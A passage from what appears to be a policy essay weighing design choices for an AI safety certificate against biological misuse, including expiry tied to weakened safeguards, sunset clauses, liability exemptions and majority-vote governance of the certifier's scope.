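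Expiry dates are essential for a product that changes so quickly, but repeated trials are expensive, and a badly written expiry rule could make models less safe. If any change cancelled the certificate, a developer might delay an urgent repair to its filters. The invented certificate above therefore lapses when the developer weakens safeguards, not when it strengthens them. Someone still has to decide whether a particular change weakens or strengthens them. Cihon and colleagues also suggested a sunset clause, which would end the whole programme unless its managers updated the criteria. That protects against an outdated test, but a useful programme could end because its managers failed to agree in time.

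Lawmakers should also not exempt certificate holders from liability or other duties. This is probably the most valuable remedy, because an exemption could leave people harmed in other ways unable to sue. But without an exemption, demand for the certificate would be weaker, since legal protection is one of the few things that would persuade a reluctant developer to pay for the trial. As a compromise, courts could consider the certificate as evidence of care, but only in cases about biological misuse.

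Finally, the certifier could review its scope every year and decide by majority vote, which would prevent a single veto from blocking changes, as has happened with the definition of conflict diamonds. But a majority could also remove harms, and developers might try to fill the seats. The rules could require a simple majority to add a harm and two-thirds to drop one, and reserve seats for representatives of victims of fraud, surveillance and discrimination. A scope that is easier to widen than to narrow will tend to grow, though, and after enough additions the certifier would have the same problem as the Danish label, with more criteria than it could check or explain.
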